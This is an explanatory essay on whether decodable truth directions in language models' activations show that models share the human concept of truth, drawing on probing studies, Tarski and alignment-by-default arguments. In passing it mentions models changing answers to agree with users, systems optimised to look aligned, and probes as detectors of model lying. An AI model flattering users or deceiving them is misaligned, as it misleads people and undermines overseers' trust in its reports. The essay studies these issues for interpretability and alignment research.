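# Whether a decodable truth feature shows that language models share the human concept of truth

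## What is a truth feature, and why would it matter for alignment by default?

A truth feature is a pattern inside a language model that separates true statements from false ones. Language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text, and they compute long lists of numbers between reading a sentence and making a prediction. In the early 2020s, researchers began to find that a very simple classifier given only those numbers can often sort true sentences from false ones.

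The finding could help catch models that produce falsehoods. It also bears on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. Some people in the field suspect that a network trained on human data learns human concepts. If so, ordinary training might give an AI human values without any special technical solution, a hypothesis known as alignment by default. Truth looks like a good test case because it is abstract, people care about it, and there is a way to look for it.

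### Reading truth off a model's activations

When a language model processes a sentence such as "The city of Paris is in France" or "The city of Paris is in Australia", it first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises them, partly by using information from earlier tokens. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation.

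Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. They recorded the activation at the full stop that ends each sentence. Information in such a model flows only from left to right, so only that activation can reflect the whole sentence.

A linear probe is a classifier, separate from the model, that predicts a property from an activation. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. The weights come from labelled examples. Poulis and colleagues had 1,594 statements about cities, half of them true. They fitted the weights on 1,116 and kept the other 478 for testing.

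With two numbers per activation instead of 4,096, the arithmetic is easy to follow. Suppose four sentences produce these invented activations, and the probe's weights are (1, 1):

| Statement | Activation | Weighted sum | Above the threshold of 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (3, 2) | 5 | Yes |
| Tokyo is in Japan (true) | (1, 4) | 5 | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | (2, 1) | 3 | No |
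| Tokyo is in Peru (false) | (0, 3) | 3 | No |

Neither number alone separates the true statements from the false ones. The first is 3 and 1 for the true statements and 2 and 0 for the false ones, so no cut-off works, and the same is true of the second. Each number mostly reflects whether the sentence is about Paris or Tokyo. Adding the two numbers cancels the effect of the city, so the sum depends only on whether the statement is true.

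The weights in this example are the average of the true activations, (2, 3), minus the average of the false ones, (1, 2). The threshold is the weighted sum at the midpoint between the two averages. On a graph, the weights form an arrow, called the truth direction, that points from the false cluster towards the true one. The weighted sum measures how far a point lies along that direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, calculated weights the same way from real activations, including those for the city sentences, which come from their collection.

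Poulis and colleagues set their weights by logistic regression instead. They subtract the average activation μ from each activation *h*, which moves the threshold to zero, and then convert the weighted sum into a probability:

p(true) = σ(*w* · (*h* − μ)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

With the toy weights, the true statements land at +1 and get a probability of 0.73, while the false ones land at −1 and get 0.27. Training adjusts *w* until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible.

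The usual score for such a probe is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly picked true statement scores higher than a randomly picked false one. A score of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 0 means that every false statement outranks every true one. The toy probe ranks all four true–false pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1. A probe that used only the first number would rank three of the four correctly, so its AUROC would be 0.75. On the real city statements, the probes of Poulis and colleagues were almost perfect from the fourth layer onwards.

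A probe's high score means little if the wording of the statements gives the answer away. Garg (2026) checked for this in *How High Is 0.6?* by training classifiers on only the words and letter sequences of the statements, without a language model. These classifiers labelled 46% of the city statements correctly, no better than the 50% expected from guessing. On sentences of the form "x is larger than y", they reached 99%, so a probe trained and tested on those sentences shows very little. The city result is sounder because the wording of "Paris is in France" doesn't reveal whether it is true, so that information must come from the model's activations.

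*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one mechanism by which a network that only predicts text might come to keep track of truth. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so a network that distinguishes the two kinds of text will predict the rest better. The researchers built a one-layer model and trained it on data with this property. It memorised individual facts within a few steps, and over a much longer stretch it came to separate true from false along a line. Experiments on full-sized pretrained models supported the pattern. The mechanism is plausible, but a signal that exists because it helps to predict the surrounding text may be as much about the text as about the world.

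This account concerns a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. A chat model is the same network after further training as an assistant. The distinction matters for probing because *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that the further training rearranges how a model encodes truth. It also matters because the argument for alignment by default gives each training stage a different role.

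### Wentworth's argument for alignment by default

The best-known version of the argument predates chat assistants. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), alignment researcher John Wentworth asked what would happen if AI developers simply kept adding data and computing power and used whatever seemed to work. He considered aligned AI a plausible but not likely outcome.

The argument starts from the claim that predictive power alone does not single out a concept. A simulation that followed every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they did, including what they did because of their values. In one sense it would contain those values, but no variable in it would stand for what a person cares about. Anyone who wanted to use the values as a target would still need a way to identify them among the molecules, which Wentworth calls the embedding. Similarly, a simulated forest contains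 all the trees, but nothing in the simulation marks them as trees.

Real neural networks seem to do better than the simulation. Many networks trained only for prediction have a simple embedding of "tree", either a single neuron or a direction in activation space that responds to trees. Similar results appear across different designs and datasets, which suggests they are not a quirk of any one network.

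Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, a concept that many different learners would arrive at because it summarises what is useful for prediction. The exact position of a molecule in a trunk has no detectable effect on anything far away because noise drowns it out, and the information that is still relevant at a distance fits into a short summary. A network with limited capacity needs such summaries, while the molecular simulation can track every detail without them. A learner would have little use for the concept "head or thumb but not any other body part", even though it is easy to define.

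A follow-up essay, Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), breaks the idea into three claims: for most physical systems, a short summary captures what matters at a distance; those summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought; and a wide variety of learners will converge on roughly the same summaries. If the third claim is true but the second is not, networks might all learn a summary that is not quite the human concept, and a feature that appears in every model would still not be ours. Wentworth described the hypothesis as an empirical one that nobody yet had the tools to test. The theory has moved slowly since. *The Plan*, Wentworth's research update for 2025, describes 2023 and 2024 as devoted mostly to "natural latents", a mathematical treatment of the idea.

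Wentworth extends the argument from trees to human values. He points out that "tree" is a natural abstraction even though trees are biologically messy, so human values could be one too, even though they look like a disorderly mix of impulses left over from evolution. Values would be part of the summary of a human, roughly as a branching pattern is part of the summary of a tree. A network that predicts human behaviour well might then embed values just as simply.

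In the discussion below the essay, Wentworth narrowed this claim. He was fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident about values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the concept of a tree does.

The last step concerns training after the prediction stage, when developers might collect data on what people want and train the network on it. This data is only a proxy for human values. Ratings, for instance, record what raters approved of, including their mistakes. A system that fits the data closely enough may learn to satisfy the rating process instead of the values behind it. But if the network already has a simple embedding of human values, using it may be the easiest way to fit noisy data. Wentworth describes this as using a model of human values "as a proxy for our proxy".

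For alignment by default to work, the data has to be good enough to point towards human values but too noisy for the network to learn how people collected it. Wentworth concedes that there may be no data that meets both conditions. The failure he most expected was a system optimised to look as if it works.

The essay puts numbers on these steps:

- about 70% that a broad class of systems trained for prediction ends up with a simple embedding of human values;
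- 10–20% that later training then produces an aligned system, given such an embedding;
- about 10% for the whole path in the short term, and perhaps half that in the long term, when the first aligned system would have to help align its successors.

The first two figures multiply to between 7% and 14%, which is consistent with the third. All three are one author's estimates from 2020, and one commenter on the essay called the 10% much too high. Where the doubt lies is more informative than the total. Most of it concerns the later training, so even certainty that networks embed human values would raise the total only to 10–20%.

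More recent versions rely less on physics and more on the fact that models learn from human writing. *Alignment By Default?* (Cosmos Institute, 2026) argues that text is full of promises, excuses, accusations and justifications, and that a model cannot predict it well without absorbing the norms behind them. Assistant training then selects from what the base model has already learned. The essay concludes that we should expect such models to be partially aligned by default. It also raises a serious objection to its own case, which is that an actor who can play a saint and a villain equally well isn't necessarily a saint.

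If models and humans share a concept because the world's structure makes it useful, a truth feature should track whether statements are true. But if models share it because they imitate human writing, the feature could just as well track whether people tend to say those statements.

### From a truth feature to alignment

A decodable truth feature seems to offer evidence for this whole outlook. The line of thought runs as follows:

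1. A linear probe can decode from a model's activations whether a statement is true.
2. So the model has a concept of truth.
3. So the model has the human concept of truth, or something very close to it.
4. So models trained on human data share human concepts in general.
5. So alignment by default is more likely than it would otherwise seem.

Wentworth's 2020 essay does not discuss truth probes, so this chain is a reconstruction, not a quotation. Someone would have to accept each step to treat probing results as good news about alignment.

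The first premise has considerable support. Ying and colleagues tested definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Probes scored above 0.95 AUROC on the kind of statement they were trained on, and generally worked well on the other kinds too. But the same probes scored only about 0.55 on cases where the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. The first premise therefore holds for many kinds of statement, but not in every setting where truth matters.

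Each later step needs its own argument. A probe detects information in the activations, which doesn't show that the model has a concept or uses one. A concept can match the human one on sentences about cities and differ from it elsewhere. Truth could also be an unusually easy concept to learn. And a system can represent what people value without acting on it.

Probing experiments can most directly test the step from decodability to a shared concept of truth, but a successful probe has three other possible explanations. The probe may have found a distractor feature, meaning another prominent property that correlates with truth in the test sentences, such as how strongly "Paris" and "France" are associated. It may have found part of the model's representation of who is speaking, which separates reliable sources from unreliable ones. Or it may have found consensus truth, meaning what people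 or most experts accept, whether or not they are correct. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their experiments leave this last possibility open, since they used only simple, uncontroversial statements. For "The city of Paris is in France", all three explanations predict the same result as a genuine concept of truth.

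## What would count as sharing the human concept of truth?

Two people can sort every case they meet in the same way and still use different concepts. The philosopher W. V. Quine gave a standard example in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). The terms "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" perhaps apply to exactly the same animals, yet they differ in meaning. Philosophers call the set of things a term applies to its extension, so two terms can have the same extension and still express different concepts.

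Suppose someone sorts animals by whether they have a heart. A machine that checks only for kidneys could reproduce the sorting without a mistake. Testing it on more ordinary animals would not expose the difference, but testing it on an animal that is still alive after a surgeon has removed both its kidneys would. Comparing what follows from having each organ would also expose the difference, since a heart pumps blood and kidneys filter it.

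A truth probe raises the same problem, since "true" and "widely accepted" have the same extension on simple sentences about cities. Talk of a shared concept could therefore mean any of three things:

- the model sorts the same sentences as true and false that people do;
- the model has an internal state that carries this sorting;
- the model uses that state as people use the concept of truth.

A successful probe is evidence only for the internal state.

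In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) sets two conditions for part of a model to represent a concept. The part must become active when the model meets instances of the concept, and removing or altering it must change how the concept affects the model's predictions. For example, a part that represents addition would be active whenever the network adds, and without it the network could no longer solve sums that it used to solve. Freiesleben finds little evidence that single artificial neurons meet these conditions. But the definition also covers combinations of variables, so a direction in activation space could qualify.

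Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By that standard, "widely accepted" and "said by a reliable source" are both human concepts. If a truth feature tracked one of these, the model would still have a human concept, but not the concept of truth.

Networks can also learn concepts that people do not use. Freiesleben's evidence that networks learn human concepts includes transfer learning, where what a network has learned on one task helps it with another. The evidence that they learn non-human concepts includes adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail, and image classifiers that rely on predictive textures people do not use. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some concepts of each kind. Even a network that uses a human concept may not use the one the task seems to require.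 One classifier told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, not by any concept of a wolf. Success at a human task therefore does not guarantee that a network has learned a particular human concept, and the claim that language models share the human concept of truth needs its own evidence.

### Tarski's schema

To look for that evidence, we need to know what the human concept involves. The logician Alfred Tarski proposed a precise minimum. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth*, wanted a definition that would capture the existing notion of truth instead of introducing a new one, and started from this example:

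"Snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white.

This looks trivial, but the two halves are about different things. The left half is about a sentence, which is why it has quotation marks, and the right half is about snow. The general form is:

*X* is true if, and only if, *p*,

where *p* stands for any sentence of the language and *X* for a name of that sentence. Each instance is only a partial definition, since it explains the truth of one sentence. Tarski counts a full definition of truth as adequate if every such instance follows from it.

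Several features of truth follow from the schema and ordinary logic. "Snow is not white" is true if and only if snow is not white, and in that case "snow is white" is not true. A sentence and its negation therefore have opposite truth values. Similarly, "snow is white and grass is green" is true if and only if both parts are true. The schema also applies to any subject, because *p* can be about cities, numbers or anything else.

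Finally, truth does not depend on who says or believes the sentence, since the right half of the schema mentions neither a speaker nor a believer. "The Earth orbits the Sun" was true a thousand years ago, when hardly anyone accepted it. If we replace "true" with "widely accepted", the schema fails wherever most people are wrong.

Tarski thought the schema fitted everyday usage to a considerable extent but admitted that he could be mistaken. He wrote that "true", like other everyday words, is ambiguous. Ulatowski's *Ordinary Truth in Tarski and Næss* notes that Tarski suggested statistical questionnaires could settle the matter.

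### How people use the word "true"

A 1938 study by the Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss, described in Asay's *Arne Næss's Experiments in Truth*, drew on interviews with 300 people, none of them professional philosophers. Among other things, the interviewers asked whether all true things have something in common. The answers included every theory of truth that philosophers were discussing, and no theory had a majority. Næss concluded that it makes no sense to speak of *the* common-sense view of truth. Ulatowski reads the results more favourably to Tarski, arguing that they support Tarski's schema along with other views.

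Asay argues that people's different theories of truth do not show that they have different concepts of it. Philosophers too hold rival theories of truth, and we normally take them to disagree about one thing, which requires a shared concept. Some of the people Næss interviewed may also have had no theory until an interviewer asked for one. The way people apply the word "true" is better evidence of their concept than the definitions they give.

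In a later study of usage, published in 1953, Næss used a questionnaire to ask 129 students at the University of Oslo which sentences made the same assertion. For "There is at least one copy of the Bible in the University Library", 87% of those who answered saw no difference when "It is true that" was added at the start. The figure was 81% for a forecast of rain and 75% for a negative sentence about the Bible. These results fit the schema well. The figure fell to 44% for Darwin's theory of selection, but students had to imagine a statement of the theory instead of reading one, so it is unclear what they were comparing.

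The same study suggests that probes should be tested on negated sentences as well as affirmative ones. In the affirmative sentence about the Bible, 91% of students equated "it is true that" with "it is perfectly certain that", but only 7% did so in the negative version. Affirmative sentences alone would therefore have made two different concepts look like one. Asay's explanation is that the instructions asked when a person would be warranted in accepting each sentence, which is a looser relation than sameness of meaning. Many students may have thought that only perfect certainty entitles someone to call something true.

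More recent experiments ask people whether a statement in a story is true. One story in *Empirical Studies on Truth and the Project of Re-engineering Truth* (Reuter and Brun, 2022) is about Maria, a watch collector, who tells a friend that she has a certain Rolex in her safe. She bought it years ago and has no reason to doubt that it is there, but a burglar has stolen it. Her statement is false by Tarski's schema, yet 57% of the people who read the story called it true. In a second story, Jill told Robert she would go to a party, so he says she is there, but she has changed her plans. Of the people who read that story, 60% called his statement true.

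Reuter and Brun then reversed the design, so that the answers matched the facts but clashed with something the speaker had forgotten. This time 65% called Robert's answer true, but only 35% called Maria's true. Reuter and Brun conclude that "true" has two senses, correspondence with reality and coherence with other beliefs, which in these stories are the speaker's own.

People may have been judging whether Maria was honest rather than whether her answer was true. To test this, Reuter and Brun asked one group whether she had answered to the best of her knowledge before asking whether her answer was true. In that group, 51% called it true, compared with 71% in a group that was asked about truth straight away. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. Some people probably did confuse truth with honesty, but others who called the answer true seem not to have.

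The wording of the question turns out to matter a great deal. Ricciardi and Reuter, in *Truth and Perspective*, gave 435 people a similar story, in which a speaker (A) makes a well-founded claim (P) that turns out to be wrong. Each person answered one of six questions:

| Question | Answered "yes" |
|---|---|
| Did A speak in a true way about the subject matter? | 90% |
| Has A said the truth? | 74% |
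| Is A's answer true? | 41% |
| Is it true what A said? | 40% |
| Is the statement enclosed within quotation marks true? | 17% |
| Is it true that P? | 3% |

All 435 people had correctly answered a separate question about the facts, so those who said "yes" knew that P did not match reality. Of those who said "yes", 76% reported taking the speaker's perspective, compared with 16% of those who said "no". Ricciardi and Reuter leave several explanations open. "True" may have two senses, or a single sense that always depends on a perspective. People may add the speaker's perspective in this particular case, perhaps out of charity towards someone honest. Or they may unconsciously replace "true" with "truthful". Earlier experiments found the same split in German and Mandarin.

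Given this variation in usage, the best candidate for the concept a model should share is the one people use to answer "Is it true that P?" People agree on it almost unanimously, it fits Tarski's schema, and it corresponds to the labels in a typical probing dataset, where the sentences have no speaker. But the speaker-relative use is just as human, and a network that predicts human text well would benefit from learning both. A feature that tracked what the speaker knew would match part of human usage but would not support the argument.

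The 3% result shows that people can set the speaker's beliefs aside, but it cannot show that they set aside their own. The readers knew that P was false, so P conflicted with both the facts and their own beliefs. Reuter and Brun had avoided this wording for that reason. In practice, people can sort sentences by the facts only by relying on what they take the facts to be.

### Belief is a different target

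A language model is in the same position, because it can only sort sentences by the information it has. Much of the philosophical work on probes is therefore about whether models have beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as the four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

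Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly correct on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. It is required because true beliefs should help to explain why the model performs well. If they don't, there is little point in attributing beliefs to it. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language, where we would begin with whether it is raining rather than with monetary policy. A drawback is that a test of accuracy has to use settled facts, where being true coincides with other properties, such as being "believed by most Westerners".

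Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to fit together. If a method can decode a model's beliefs that Paris is in France and that Proust was French, it should also work on a sentence that joins the two with "and". It should give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Theories of rational belief usually require such consistency, and without it we could not say that the model has one view of the world. Some early probes failed this test when researchers added negated sentences.

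A test of coherence has the advantage of needing no answer key. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other, so the two probabilities should add up to 1. But coherence is easy to satisfy, since the sentences that are true in some other possible world are coherent with one another even though they don't describe ours.

Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. If a model stored truth along one line but reversed the direction when the topic changed from cities to numbers, Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as two methods. They require uniformity because researchers want to find out what a model believes about questions they cannot answer themselves, and so need a method that carries over from questions they can answer. A model without a uniform representation might still keep track of truth in different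 ways for different subjects, and better tools might reveal a common pattern that simple probes miss.

The last criterion, use, requires the model to draw on the representation when it produces text, because beliefs are supposed to guide action. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, then pushing its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model had been relying on that belief, it might now recommend the newspaper. Real cases are harder to predict because behaviour also depends on aims. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from accurate beliefs but would use them differently.

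Coherence and uniformity correspond closely to what Tarski's schema requires of truth. None of the criteria corresponds to truth's independence from what anyone believes, and none could, because a belief always belongs to someone. For example, a sensible believer gives "the number of stars is even" and "the number of stars is odd" a probability of about one half each, although one of them is true.

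An animal or system can also have beliefs without having the concept of truth. A dog can believe that there is food in its bowl without any idea of what it is for a sentence to be true. As Asay puts it, someone who has the concept can think about truth as such. That includes recognising that a belief, even one's own, might be mistaken, and understanding "everything the witness said is true" without knowing what the witness said.

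A probe that met all four criteria would therefore show that a model tracks how things are, as far as it can tell. That could be enough to catch a model that states what it does not believe. Showing that a model shares our concept of truth takes more, because a model might have one internal state that marks how things are and separate machinery for handling the word "true". In people the two are connected, since anyone who judges that snow is white will normally also judge that "snow is white" is true. A model that shared the concept should show the same connection.

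### Does self-reference rule out a truth probe?

A more radical objection is that no probe could capture truth, however good the model. In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma asks how a probe should score the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

The probe cannot correctly classify the sentence "The probe returns FALSE for this sentence." If the probe returns TRUE, the sentence misdescribes the probe's output, so it is false and the probe is wrong. If the probe returns FALSE, the sentence describes the output correctly, so it is true and the probe is wrong again. This diagonal argument doesn't depend on how the probe works, so a more complicated classifier would also fail.

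Jansma also tried it on a small scale, using 120 sentences to train a probe on Qwen3.5-4B. The probe labelled 94% of 36 new sentences correctly. Its scores on diagonal sentences were erratic, although it handled "This sentence is written in English" well.

One possible reply is to allow degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Suppose the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", has the value *x*. Since the sentence denies its own truth, its value must also be 1 − *x*, so *x* = 1/2 is consistent. But no score works for another sentence that Jansma gives, "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5". If its score is below 0.5, the sentence is true and its score should be 1. If its score is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false and its score should be 0. We could exclude sentences of this kind, but then the language could no longer make exact claims about truth scores.

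The argument is valid and shows that no fixed probe can label every English sentence correctly, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a model shares our concept of truth. Alice cannot correctly judge the sentence "Alice will answer 'false' when we ask her about this sentence", yet nobody would conclude that she lacks the concept of truth. Once she answers "false", everyone else can see that the sentence is true. In the same way, anyone who reads the probe's output can tell whether Jansma's sentence is true. A sentence of this kind defeats only the particular judge it is about, whether that judge is a probe or a person.

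The liar sentence is a deeper problem, because an onlooker is no better off. Let *s* be the sentence "*s* is not true". Tarski's schema then implies that *s* is true if and only if *s* is not true, which is a contradiction. Tarski traced the contradiction to languages that contain names for their own sentences and a word "true" that applies to them, and in which the ordinary laws of logic hold. English appears to be such a language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* explains that Tarski avoided the paradox by defining truth for one language in another language.

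The schema that best captures our concept of truth leads to paradox in everyday language, yet people go on using the word "true". A model that had exactly our concept would have the same problem, so failure on diagonal sentences cannot disqualify a truth feature unless it also disqualifies people.

### Tests for a shared concept

The standard, then, is not perfection on every sentence. If a decoded feature amounts to the human concept of truth, or to the part of it that a probe can reach, we should expect most of the following:

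- Its score reverses when a sentence is negated, follows the logic of "and" and "or", and stays the same when only the wording changes.
- One method of decoding works on subjects and types of statement that played no part in fitting the probe.
- It still separates true from false when other prominent properties, such as how familiar a sentence sounds, no longer line up with truth.
- It does not change merely because a different speaker makes the statement or a user disagrees with it.
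- Where popular or expert opinion is wrong and the model has the information to know better, it sides with the facts.
- Altering it changes the model's answers, including answers to questions that never mention truth, in the way that a change of belief would.
- The model draws on the same feature when it judges that snow is white and when it judges that "snow is white" is true.

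## How closely does the decoded signal behave like truth?

The tests of logic and new subjects are the easiest to run. A researcher fits a probe on one set of sentences, then tries it on negated sentences, other topics or statements that are harder to check. Early results were discouraging. Later ones are much better, although they vary with the model's size and the layer the probe reads.

### The trouble with "not"

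Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) introduced an influential early set of probes. These were small neural networks, so they could use more complicated patterns than a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum. Their average accuracy ranged from 71% to 83%, depending on the language model.

Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), tested probes of this kind on sentences containing "not", and accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, around the level of guessing. The probes had probably found a property that accompanies truth in affirmative sentences but not in negated ones. Missing knowledge is a less plausible explanation, because anyone who knows that Paris is in France can tell that "Paris is not in France" is false.

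Marks and Tegmark suspected this too, and they built cleaner sets of sentences to investigate it, each with one topic and one template. Besides the city sentences, the sets include Spanish translations ("The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", which is false), comparisons of numbers, and negated versions of the city and Spanish sentences. False city sentences name each country about as often as true ones do, so a sentence that ends in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. Where "and" joins two city statements, each is true with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71), independently of the other, so the whole sentence is true half the time.

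With these sentences, probes transferred across topics surprisingly well. In the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, probes trained only on "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" labelled more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. Garg found that the wording of the "larger than" sentences gives away the answer, so a high score on those sentences is uninformative. But a shortcut based on number words wouldn't help with Spanish vocabulary, so the transfer is much better evidence than the original score.

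The results depended on model size. In the 7-billion-parameter model, sentences comparing two numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion model, true and false sentences separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences, so a probe trained on one kind would have labelled true sentences of the other kind false and false ones true. The two kinds separated in the same direction only in the 70-billion model. Marks and Tegmark concluded that larger models represent more general properties of what they read.

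### One direction for truth and one that flips

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negated sentences with two directions instead of one. Let *t* be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let *n* be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The activation *h* is then roughly

*h* ≈ μ + *t* · *G* + *t* · *n* · *P*,

where μ is the average activation for the topic. *G* is a general truth direction: true sentences lie further along it than false ones, with or without a "not". *P* depends on polarity, meaning whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. Along *P*, true sentences lie on one side if they are affirmative and on the other if they are negated.

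Suppose each activation has only two numbers, with μ = (0, 0), *G* = (1, 0) and *P* = (0, 2). A probe trained on the two affirmative sentences below has weights that point from the false activation to the true one, in the direction (1, 2). A probe trained on all four sentences has weights that point from the average false activation to the average true one, in the direction (1, 0).

| Statement | *t* | *n* | Activation | Score, affirmative training only | Score, training on all four |
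|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe trained only on affirmative sentences gets both negated sentences wrong, but it still picks up a signal, since its ranking is perfectly reversed. The second number in each activation is high whenever Paris and France appear together and low whenever Paris and Australia do, so it tracks whether the sentence would be true without the "not".

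The formula also predicts when this will happen. A probe trained on affirmative sentences has weights proportional to *G* + *P*, and a true negated sentence lies at *G* − *P* from the average. Its score is therefore

(*G* + *P*) · (*G* − *P*) = |*G*|² − |*P*|²,

which is 1 − 4 = −3 in the example. If *P* is longer than *G*, the probe reverses on negated sentences. If they are equally long, it does no better than chance, and if *G* is longer, it works.

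In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) found that a direction fitted to affirmative sentences in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model, reversed almost completely on negated ones. Its AUROC was 0.981 on new affirmative sentences and 0.079 on negated sentences, where the general direction, *G*, scored 0.954. Vicidomini also looked for the direction along which paired true and false sentences differed most, using both affirmative and negated pairs without marking which were which. This direction aligned almost exactly with *P* (a cosine of 0.959, where 1 is perfect alignment) and only weakly with *G* (0.157). In that model, at that layer, the most prominent difference between true and false sentences was not the one that follows truth.

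Training on both polarities can recover *G*. Bürger and colleagues also built a classifier that combines a sentence's position along the truth direction with its position along a second direction, which distinguishes affirmative from negated sentences. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) gives the formulas. The classifier is a better lie detector, but its value as evidence of a shared concept is less clear, because Bürger and colleagues had to know that negation was a problem before they could correct for it, and other kinds of sentence might need corrections that nobody has thought of.

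### Early layers and later ones

The relative strength of the two directions varies across a model's layers. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in activations each direction accounts for in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, *P* accounted for about 38% and *G* for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and by the middle layers *G* accounted for the larger share.

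Transfer followed the pattern that the formula predicts. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on affirmative city sentences had an AUROC close to 0 on the negated ones, while in the middle layers the same kind of probe worked well. The almost perfect scores that these probes reach on affirmative sentences by the fourth layer are therefore misleading, because at that depth the probes detect a feature that the word "not" doesn't affect. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, where the directions for city sentences and their negations are opposed at first, then at right angles, and finally aligned.

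A natural interpretation is that the model first registers whether Paris and France belong together and only later takes the "not" into account. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues regard the two-direction picture as describing one stage of a transition across layers. If they are right, a claim that a model has or lacks a truth feature is incomplete unless it specifies the layer.

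Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, examined the effect of model size. They trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics, including animals, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negated versions in eight Llama models. The probes failed on every topic in the two 7-billion-parameter models, but succeeded on four topics in the 8-billion and 13-billion models, five in the 70-billion base model and all six in its chat version. Four types of probe, one of them a neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's, gave similar results in the more capable models. Bao and colleagues concluded that the earlier failures came mainly from the models rather than the probes.

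That conclusion is plausible, but "success" here means only an AUROC above 0.5, which is a low bar. The choice of layer may also explain some of the failures. Bao and colleagues read the 8-billion-parameter models at layers 12 and 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly balanced. A later layer might have done better.

Two of their other results are clearer. When they replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on sentences about animals, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The signal therefore comes from training, and a probe cannot find it in just any large set of numbers. Probes trained on single statements also did better than chance on pairs joined by "and" or "or", although "or" was harder on three of the topics.

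### Five kinds of truth

City locations and Spanish vocabulary are both matters of memorised fact. Ying and colleagues used a wider range, with definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the first four kinds, about 1,200 statements of each, and the researchers removed poor or ambiguous ones. Each false statement is a true one altered by adding "not", changing a quantity ("Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes") or substituting a wrong detail ("Berlin is the capital of France").

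The probes transferred well among the five kinds. The definitional probe, for example, scored 0.99 on empirical statements. One weakness of the design is that the researchers made false statements by negating true ones, so "not" appears mostly in false statements, and the data contain few of the true negations on which the early probes failed. The ethical statements partly make up for this. Each describes an action and then says either "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong", and which is correct depends on the action. A probe that had only learned to treat "not" as a sign of falsehood would do badly on them.

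Ying and colleagues compared the probes' weights to find out why some probes transfer and others don't. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Most pairs of probes looked unrelated by this measure, even pairs that transferred almost perfectly, because the activations contain 8,192 numbers but vary substantially along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can differ greatly along all the other directions with no effect on their scores.

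Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the comparison by how much the activations vary:

cos_Σ(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / (√(*a*ᵀΣ*a*) · √(*b*ᵀΣ*b*)),

where *a* and *b* are the two sets of weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each direction. Suppose that activations have two independent numbers, with variances of 9 and 0.1, and that two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which makes them look like near opposites. The weighted version is (9 − 0.9)/(9 + 0.9) ≈ 0.82, because the probes agree about the number that actually varies.

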